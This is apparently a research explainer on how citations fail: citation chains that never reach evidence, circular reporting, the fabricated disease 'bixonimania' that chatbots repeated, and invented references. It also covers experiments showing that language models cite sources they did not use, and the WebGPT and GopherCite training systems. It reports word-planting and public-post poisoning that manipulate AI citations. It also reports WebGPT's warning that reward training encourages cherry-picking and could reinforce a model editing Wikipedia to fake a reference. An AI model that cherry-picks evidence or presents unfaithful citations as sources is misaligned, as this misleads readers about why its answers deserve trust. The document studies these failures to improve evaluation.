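A reader can catch diversion, transmutation and dead ends by reading each cited paper carefully. Catching amplification and citation bias, which is cherry-picking on a larger scale, usually requires mapping the whole citation network.

Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim and 28 critical ones, but this comparison can exaggerate the imbalance because chains multiply quickly in any network. If ten papers appear one after another and each cites all the earlier ones, there are 2⁸, or 256, chains from the last paper to the first. Counting individual citations is fairer, and the result is still very lopsided, with 636 supportive and 21 critical.

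Greenberg also simulated a network in which every supportive statement cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities. He did not test whether the claim about β amyloid was true. He also chose a single disputed belief, so his study can't show how common the problem is.

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced the familiar claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents that gave one of these figures or were cited as a source for it. About 80% of the citation chains for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, ended in a document that didn't contain the number or gave it without data or a source. At least six documents cited a United Nations report for the 40%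 figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

As the claims were repeated, an uncertain figure became definite in about 9% of the chains, and a definite one became uncertain in about 8%. A broken chain removes a reason to believe a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The figures here may not be far wrong. When Puy and colleagues recalculated them from available data, they got 18–50% for wheat and maize and 45–90% for water.

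### Circular reporting on Wikipedia

The encyclopedia entry *Circular reporting* describes a variant in which a reliable publication repeats an unsourced claim from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors can then cite that publication as the claim's source.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student in New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add that it was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up. Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that the name had since appeared in British newspapers and a university press book, and that the Wikipedia article now cited a 2010 piece in the *Telegraph* for it. Wikipedia's edit history shows that this citation is circular, because the name was in the article two years before the *Telegraph* piece.

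Because the claim was about what people call the animal, repeating it eventually made it partly true, which can't happen with a claim about whether a disease exists.

### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and put two fake papers on a preprint server, a website for research that hasn't been through peer review. In an interview with Feltman, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she described the clues they left. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section states that the paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank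 colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Smithsonian magazine, relying on reporting by *Nature*, says that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of the chatbot answers it describes were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, the chatbot suggested bixonimania after ruling out more common explanations.

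The claim then reached a medical journal. On 27 November 2024 *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 people with dark circles under their eyes. Its discussion section calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites a reference. The journal retracted the study on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and says the study's authors disagree with the decision. Eleven days later the preprint server withdrew one of the fake papers, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024).

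For 16 months, then, a person or a search tool could have found the disease in blog posts, preprints and a peer-reviewed journal. All of these came from one invention, although they look like three kinds of evidence.

It is less clear which pages influenced the chatbots. The server posted that fake paper on 6 May 2024, so it can't explain answers from April. The blog posts or the other fake paper are more likely sources. Osmanovic Thunström also says the journal article made chatbots treat the disease as more real. This is plausible, but she doesn't describe a test comparing answers from before and after the article appeared.

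Anyone can use the route she used. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which material posted on publicly accessible platforms appeared in the citations and text of AI search answers.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and authors copy them into their papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this happens by looking up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references also fail to match a database entry, so the researchers subtracted the failure rate from before chatbots. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, invented references made up an estimated 0.2% to 0.4% of all references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN,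 which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities.

The researchers checked the published journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

Once an invented reference is in print, it can look real to someone who searches for it. Information Matters explains that Google Scholar collects both papers and the references in them, so a paper that was never written can still have an entry. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024.

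This makes checking difficult, as their own method shows. As a last step, they accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. An invented reference therefore drops out of their count once enough authors have copied it, which is one reason the true total may be higher.

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a journal editor, came across a submitted manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper listed under his name that he had never written. When he searched for the title, he found it again with a co-author added and a different journal (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*).

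A later study of this reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, found that invented references combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. Two writers could therefore get similar fake references from a chatbot without copying each other, and a search would seem to show that both had found the same paper.

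But a reference that fails to match isn't necessarily invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and found 30 invented references in 14 of them, but most of the suspicious references were valid variants or ordinary errors. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 16 papers that cited a real paper on a method called AugMix under the wrong title. They traced the mistake to OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button may have supplied the wrong title.

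The AugMix example has since become a small case of citation diversion. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites GhostCite for the finding that "the same fabricated citation" appeared in 16 papers, but Xu and colleagues had classed the citation as an error in the details of a real paper.

### Encyclopedias written by AI

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its Grok model. The *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in response to more than a dozen questions from the newspaper. The test shows that one model's writing can become another model's source, but it was small and journalists chose the questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

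A Grokipedia page is a model's output and needs evidence of its own. Some pages are adapted from Wikipedia, so an answer that cites both may have only one source for a claim, or none if the Wikipedia article doesn't cite a source for it.

### Why three sources may count as one

Bayes' rule shows how much difference copying makes. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each independent source:

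likelihood ratio = P(the source makes the claim | the claim is true) / P(the source makes the claim | the claim is false).

Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that each source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
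| Three independent sources | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 | 87% |
| Three copies of one source | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |

Someone who mistakes the copies for independent sources will be 87% confident in a claim that is more likely false than true. A support score can't reveal the mistake, because all three pages support the claim whether they are copies or independent sources.

The last row assumes that the people who copied the claim would have done so whether or not it was true. If they check it first, their copies add some evidence. Suppose two writers each repeat 90% of the true claims they come across and 60% of the false ones, and check independently of each other. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise to 0.75 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 1.69, which gives a probability of 63%. A careful newspaper or journal can therefore add weight to a claim it didn't originate.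 *Cureus* published the sentence about bixonimania even though the journal would normally count as a filter of this kind.

Sources can also be partly independent. The four supportive papers in Greenberg's network came from one laboratory and shared some technical weaknesses, but they weren't copies of each other, so together they should count for more than one source and less than four.

### How to trace a claim

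1. **Write down the exact claim,** including any number and any "may" or "about".
2. **Open each cited page and follow its source for that claim.** Puy and colleagues sorted documents into five groups, which work well here: those that contain original data, cite another source, give no source, don't contain the claim, or are inaccessible.
3. **Mark where the evidence enters.** This might be a measurement, an official record or an eyewitness account. Compare its wording with the claim from step 1.
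4. **Merge pages that have one origin.** Identical phrases, unusual figures and shared mistakes suggest copying, and dates help show who copied whom.
5. **Record broken chains.** A page that gives no source for the claim shouldn't count as another piece of evidence.

Suppose an answer says the Harbour Museum had 80,000 visitors and cites four pages. The first is the museum's annual report, which bases the figure on ticket sales. The second is a newspaper article that cites the report, and the third is a travel site that cites the newspaper. The fourth is a blog post that gives no source. All four pages support the claim, but the first three share one origin, and the blog post's figure can't be traced.

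When a chain leads to a scholarly reference, the checker should find the work itself and not just a listing. Xu and colleagues examined a reference to a paper from a 2021 computing conference, searched the complete proceedings, and confirmed that no such paper was there. Asking a language model is a poor substitute, since the models in their test judged whether references were valid with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than guessing.

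Tracing a claim to its origin is slow. For GhostCite, 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references, which is about an hour per reference if they worked full-time. They were checking only that the cited works existed and that the references gave the right details. Tracing a claim takes longer because each source may cite several others. If every page cites two others for the claim, going three steps back from one page means opening 14 more documents.

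An evaluator can keep the tracing manageable by limiting it to a random sample of claims and those that would do the most harm if false. An AI agent could do some of the work, but a mistake at any step can make the whole trace wrong.

Some citation chains can't be traced to their origin, however much effort goes into it. In the irrigation study, 11% of chains ended in documents that the researchers couldn't obtain. *Micropublications* proposes a standard format for linking each scientific claim to the data and methods behind it, which would make tracing much easier, but only for papers that use it.

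AI-written text also makes claims harder to trace. A model can restate a claim in new words, removing the shared phrases that would reveal copying. If it wrote the claim from memory, there may be no earlier page to check, because a model's weights don't keep a readable record of which document each claim came from.

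## Testing whether the cited source produced the answer

A claim can have a sound, traceable source that played no part in producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this after-the-fact citation with a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Suppose one retrieved document states this fact and another only praises Berlin's nightlife. A citation to the nightlife document fails a support check, but a citation to the first document passes even if the model answered from its training. The output is identical to what the model would write if it had taken the answer from that document.

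### How answers get their citations

Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer. The simplest of these write from memory and then search for documents that support what they wrote. Others write from retrieved documents but add the citations in a separate step. Anthropic describes a research system of its own in which a "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong.

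When a separate step adds citations after the answer is written, Wallat and colleagues consider them unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. That seems too strong for a system that writes from its documents. The later step may still cite the page used to write the answer, although nothing in the design ensures that it will.

Citing afterwards also has advantages. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that takes any model's answer, searches for evidence, and edits whatever the evidence doesn't support. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off between coverage and the correctness of citations. In both approaches, citation quality depended mainly on retrieval.

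### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested a model that produces its own citations, because they expected it to be more faithful than a system that adds them later. Their definition of a faithful citation, which requires the document to have had a causal effect on the statement, has two consequences that an experiment can check:

- **Changed evidence.** If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way.
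- **Irrelevant additions.** If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

The experiment checks for irrelevant additions. It uses Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents.

1. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages, with citations.
2. The researchers took a cited statement, usually just a few words such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
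3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers recorded whether it now cited that document.

The model cited 12% of the altered documents when they came from an unrelated source. It cited 57% of those it had rated relevant but not cited the first time, and 55% of those it had already cited for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this result as "up to 57% of the citations" being unfaithful, but the figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited in a test designed to elicit such citations. It doesn't estimate how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment also covers one model and one set of questions, and it assumes that the added words don't change how the model reaches its answer.

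The experiment also lacked a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it on the open model Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often the model cited each document without the planted words. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen them for being cited. With the planted words, it was 79–90%. A high rate for such documents is therefore no evidence that planting caused the citations, and Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% may have the same problem. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim they had copied, planting had an effect in 11–20% of cases.

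The retrieved but uncited documents give a cleaner result, since their control rate is zero. Planting the words in such a document led the model to cite it for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set that used other web text. The rate was 14% on the Wikipedia set that Wallat and colleagues also used, far below their 57%. The two experiments used different models, chose documents differently and counted different things, so neither figure describes language models in general.

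In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

This shows that a few matching words can move a citation. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have relied on the Ledger article both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have been following its prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages, because one of those passages contained the words after the planting. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

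They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited sources measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did about three percentage points worse on the web text. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more.

### Changing a value in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, check what happens when the evidence changes. Their substitution test has four steps:

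1. Ask a question, and find a value (often a year) that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. Skip the question if it contains the value itself.
2. Replace that value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the false value comes back, count the answer as coming from the passages. If the original value comes back, count it as coming from memory. If neither does, discard the case.

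In one case, the researchers changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B. The model still answered 1977 and cited three of the passages, so the date counts as coming from memory. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model repeated the false date, so that answer counts as coming from the passages.

The researchers put 800 factual questions to each of six open models, with five passages per question.

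| Model (billions of weights) | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often didn't follow the citation format. The other four cited sources almost as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so a citation is very weak evidence of where an answer came from.

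Within the Qwen family, the share of answers from memory rose with size, although the differences between the three largest models are too small to be certain. The rise may be because larger models generally memorize more. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce a value without any passages, 13.2% of its answers came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. Size doesn't fully explain the rate, though, since Llama's was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest in size.

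These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, so a model that took 2016 from the title would seem to have answered from memory. The researchers discovered the problem when people labeled a sample without seeing the existing labels. Correcting the problem lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Anyone who edits documents to test a model should check every place where the original value could remain.

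The rates also depend on how far the false year is from the true one. The main results use false years 18 to 40 years from the truth. The rates fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for the 14-billion-weight model when the false years were only two to five years away, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when they were more than a century away. Rejecting an impossible date is arguably good judgement, so the figures for nearby years are the better guide to how often a model ignores a plausible passage.

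Qwen2.5-14B gave an unanticipated kind of answer in about a quarter of its records (140 cases). It reported both the altered value and the one it remembered, and noted that the source looked wrong. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the planted year, 2029, but added that "this could be an error in the provided information". Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because they report the altered value. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. A reader would probably prefer such an answer to either value alone, since it shows the conflict.

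The test shows only which source the model follows when its memory and the passages disagree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. In the original exchange, where the passages agreed with its memory, either could have produced those answers. The rates therefore count answers that stayed the same when the passages were changed, and they may miss others that came mostly from memory.

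The test works only for values that a program can find and replace, and these were much rarer in long explanations and lists than in short factual answers. It also hasn't covered the largest commercial models. But it needs no access to a model's internals, so an evaluator who controls the passages could run it on any system.

### Why the entailment check missed the memory answers

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model would give lower support scores to the memory answers. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random memory answer scores lower than a random passage answer. Guessing would give 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models. Three other entailment models were no more useful.

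For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the cited passages in the 35 memory cases contained the answer's value, because the researchers had removed it. Yet the memory answers had a higher average entailment score (0.329) than the passage answers (0.214).

Abbas and colleagues attribute this result to models answering from memory and picking citations that agree with their answers. That explains why a support check fails in ordinary use, but not why it failed here, because after the editing no passage contained the remembered value. A careful reader would have failed all 35 citations. The scorer missed a plain contradiction between two dates, which is a weakness of that scorer (an earlier section covers how unreliable scorers can be). With the original passages, the limitation is more basic, since the values match and even a perfect scorer would pass the citations.

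### What triggers a citation inside one model

The planting results and a study of one model's internal workings both suggest that citations can follow matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss asked Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. One question asked for the capital of Uganda, and the useful document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda".

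A model processes text in layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other, a few at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the model's tendency to start a citation. Let *D* be the model's preference for the opening bracket of a citation over a full stop. Then

score = (*D* after copying − *D* with the irrelevant document) / (*D* with the useful document − *D* with the irrelevant document).

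When the activations come from the run with the useful document, a score of 0 means they had no effect and 1 means they fully restored the citation.

The important activations were spread over many parts of the model. Early layers appear to mark "Uganda" in the document and pass the mark to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activations at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer had less effect, which is surprising if the model cites a document because it found the answer there.

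Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shortcut, checking whether the document and the question mention the same thing. If so, the model might cite a document about Uganda's lakes when answering a question about Uganda's capital. They could also adjust citing almost separately from answering. A 20% increase in the strength of the parts they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct.

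They suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering. But they didn't trace how the model forms its answers, so they can't rule out that the two processes share important parts. The main experiments also used one fairly small model and very short documents.

### Deleting passages instead of changing them

Another way to look for a causal effect is to delete part of the model's input and see whether its answer becomes less likely. The simplest version, called leave-one-out, deletes one source at a time, which is slow when there are many. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents ways to speed this up, including using a smaller model as a stand-in, but reports that smaller stand-ins match the original model less closely.

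Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random groups of sentences instead. Suppose the input has *d* sentences. Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it goes, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability that the model writes the original statement from what remains. ContextCite finds the weights that best fit

log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, with *n* = *d*.

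Each weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much sentence *i* contributed to the statement. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to estimate the weights for an input of 98 sentences.

ContextCite helps find text that strongly influenced an answer. When researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, it ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It can also find a passage that the model misread, which a support check can't do because the passage doesn't support the answer.

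In principle, an answer from memory should get low scores for every sentence in the passage. But when Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, it separated memory answers from passage answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.507). The AUROC for leave-one-out ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models.

The Harbour Museum example shows why deletion works poorly here. Suppose two retrieved pages both give the opening time as 10, and the model also remembers it. Deleting either page changes little, because the other still gives the time. Deleting both may also change little, because the model can answer from memory even if it had been reading the time from a page. Changing the time to 9 on both pages makes the model choose between the pages and its memory. However, the comparison treats the substitution test's labels as correct. The two methods also measure different things, since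 deletion measures how much a passage contributes and substitution shows which source prevails in a conflict.

The best detectors in the comparison looked at the disputed value itself and measured how the model's predictions at that point changed when the passages were removed. Their average AUROC was 0.79, but this is still too weak for most uses. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged answer really came from memory, and suppose that missing a memory answer is *c* times as bad as flagging a sound one. Flagging is worthwhile only if *pc* > 1 − *p*, which means

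*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

If the two errors are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and no model exceeded 45%. If a missed answer is three times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold drops to 25%. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted error total by about a third for Qwen2.5-14B and by 7% or less for the other models.

### Search agents that begin with a guess

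Agents that run their own searches can use memory even earlier, when they decide what to look for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are meant to be hard to find on the web. One model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly with no search tools and four attempts per question. In more than half of the agents' search queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

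The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answers. Six models that had averaged 26.1% from memory averaged 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents. Searching had led them away from answers they could otherwise have given.

Questions about very recent facts largely avoid the problem, because the model had no chance to learn the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built it. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and scores with search were 25–40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about the same effort for both sets, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop.

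Starting with a guess is acceptable if a page that contradicts it would change the answer. People often search to check something they half remember.

### Whether the origin of a true answer matters

Whether the cited source produced the answer matters little to a reader who studies the source and judges its quality independently, provided it is sound and supports a true claim. A good page confirms a museum's opening time for a visitor whether or not the model used it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused it, and argue that some uses need only one kind while others need both. A lawyer checking whether a generated document complies with local law needs supporting sources, wherever the wording came from.

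A page chosen because it agrees with an answer is weaker evidence for that answer than a page chosen beforehand. Suppose a museum opens at either 10 or 11, with equal chances, and five independent pages each give the right time 90% of the time. If the model picks one page at random and that page gives 10, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the chance that 10 is right rises from 50% to 90%.

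Now suppose the model starts with "10" and cites any page that agrees. If 10 is right, the model will almost certainly find one. If 10 is wrong, the chance that at least one of the five pages contains the same mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1/0.41, or 2.4, and the chance that 10 is right is 71%.

The reader sees the same sentence and the same page in both cases, and opening the link doesn't help, because the page does give 10. Khan and Bhuyan write that a reader who checks such a citation finds the claim's wording and "walks away reassured". But the reader can't tell from the citation how the model reached its answer, or whether a different number on the page would have changed it.

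Developers also need to know where a false answer came from so they can tell whether to correct the documents or the model. If the museum changes its hours and updates its page, an answer taken from the page will change too, but an answer from the model's memory won't. Deleting a retracted paper from a search index won't remove its claims from a model that learned them in training.

Labelling links honestly would remove part of the problem. An ordinary citation usually implies that the answer came from the cited source, and describing the link as "a page that agrees with this answer" would avoid that implication. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out.

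### When memory corrects a bad source

A model shouldn't always prefer its documents over its memory, though, because memory can correct them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a search engine that in 2024 advised users to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock every day. Both answers accurately repeated retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article.

Pham Van and Tran tested this by giving models altered facts on questions the models could answer correctly on their own. Even when the models were free to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. When the researchers had the models write down what they knew before answering, the figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%.

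Answering from memory is generally no safer. Without documents, the same Qwen model got 44.6% of the benchmark's questions wrong and 43.4% right. Pham Van and Tran therefore have their system report both the documents' answer and the model's answer from memory, then choose one or decline to answer. For the Harbour Museum, the system might write, "The cited page gives 10, but I recall that the museum changed its Sunday opening to 11," and the citation would cover only the part that came from the page.

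## Training models to give supported answers

Once developers can measure support, they can train a model to increase it. Two early systems, WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022), did this with reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers and their evidence. Their developers also tested whether the answers were true.

### WebGPT

GPT-3 had no experience of WebGPT's browsing commands. People therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions in the same text browser, and the model learned to imitate them. Nakano and colleagues then had labellers compare pairs of the model's answers. For each pair, a labeller could:

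1. rate how trustworthy each answer's references were;
2. mark how much support each claim had and whether it was relevant;
3. compare the answers for unsupported claims, useful information and coherence; and
4. choose the more useful answer overall, or call it a tie.

For most of the project, labellers had to complete only the last step in nine out of ten comparisons. A claim counted as supported if it had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, and labellers didn't have to do their own research. The reward model learned only from the final choice, so it had no separate information about support.

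The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers and returned the one a reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers 68% of the time over those of a model trained only to imitate human demonstrations. When reinforcement learning with the same reward model was used instead, the figure was only 58%, perhaps because reinforcement learning exploits the reward model's mistakes more easily. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers 56% of the time over the human demonstrators' own answers.

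The labellers saw only the references that the model had collected. If the model found four studies against a claim and one in favour, it could earn a high score by quoting only the one in favour, and the labeller would not see the other four. Nakano and colleagues therefore warned that their procedure encourages cherry-picking. They saw an early sign of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question.

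The WebGPT paper also describes a more extreme possibility, in which a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If a model ever did this by chance, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so it had no direct way to edit pages.

WebGPT scored 75% for truth on TruthfulQA, which counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative. Only 54% of WebGPT's answers were both true and informative, though this share was also higher than GPT-3's.

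### GopherCite

GopherCite, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the reader a short quotation to check instead of a whole page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which is built from Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. The system sends the user's question to Google unchanged and gives the model text from the results. The model then fills in a template with marked slots for a claim, a document's title and a quotation from that document.

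In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence describing the cartoon's characters. While the model writes the quotation, a program allows only words that continue an exact passage from the document, so the model can't alter or invent a quotation.

The claim comes before the quotation, which means that

P(claim, quotation | question, documents) = P(claim | question, documents) × P(quotation | claim, question, documents).

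The model writes a claim first, then chooses a quotation to fit it. The documents are in its context throughout, so the claim may well come from them, but Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee this.

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were told to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false or if they needed extra information.

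Rating answers for both support and plausibility helps catch copied text that doesn't answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are "the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside", a phrase copied from a web page. The answer counted as supported but not as plausible.

The training was a loop:

1. **Collect ratings.** People judge and compare answers from the best models so far. For the first round, the researchers showed Gopher a few examples of the template and had it generate tens of thousands of answers, from which they built a training set of about 5,000 good ones.
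2. **Imitate good answers.** The model trains on answers that raters found both plausible and supported.
3. **Train a reward model.** It learns to predict which of two answers raters prefer, and whether an answer is both plausible and supported. The final training set had 33,242 rated pairs.
4. **Train against the reward.** Reinforcement learning starts from the model in step 2, with a penalty for drifting too far from it.
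5. **Repeat.** The new models supply answers for the next round of ratings.

The researchers completed the loop four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer explanations. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so its scores could not reflect a qualification in the next sentence.

The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. "Best of 64" means the reward model chose one answer from 64.

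| Method | Factual questions | Explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Reference answers and evidence selected by people | 83.5% | not available |

Each column covers only about 120 questions, and the margins of error are 6 to 8 percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance. The raters did pay attention to the evidence, since only 3.5% of correct answers passed when the researchers paired them with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article.

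GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when its best answer has a low reward score. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, the pass rate rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations.

### Supported but untrue

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA and had people rate the same answers in two ways. In the first, raters saw each claim with its quotation and judged, as usual, whether the claim was plausible and supported by the quotation. In the second, raters saw the claim without the quotation, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true and informative.

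| System | Supported and plausible | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without quotations | not rated | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Let *S* mean that an answer is supported and plausible, and *T* that it is true. Since answers that are both *S* and *T* can't outnumber those that are *T*,

P(*S* and not *T*) = P(*S*) − P(*S* and *T*) ≥ P(*S*) − P(*T*) = 59.3% − 22.4% = 36.9%.

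At least 36.9% of all GopherCite's answers were therefore supported and plausible but untrue. The share is higher if any true answer failed the support or plausibility test. At most 38% (22.4/59.3) of the supported and plausible answers were true. TruthfulQA uses questions chosen to attract false answers, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary questions.

The share of true answers in the table fell from 31.0% to 22.4% after the model learned to quote, but most of this apparent loss of truthfulness comes from a drop in noncommittal replies. Subtracting the last column from the "True" column gives the share of answers that were true but uninformative, which was 9.8% for Gopher and 0.2% for GopherCite. The share that were both true and informative rose by one point.

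GopherCite's training produced a model that almost always gave an informative answer, with a quotation to back it up, but these answers were no more likely to be true than Gopher's. About 23% of GopherCite's informative answers were true (22.2/96.9), compared with 26% of Gopher's (21.2/82.2).

### Why WebGPT did better on the same questions

The two systems and their tests differed in several ways.

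| | WebGPT | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Writes its own queries and can quote several pages | Searches for the user's exact question and quotes one page |
| Support | A reliable reference or common knowledge | The quotation must be enough |
| Quality of sources | Labellers consider it | The system trusts whatever Google returns |
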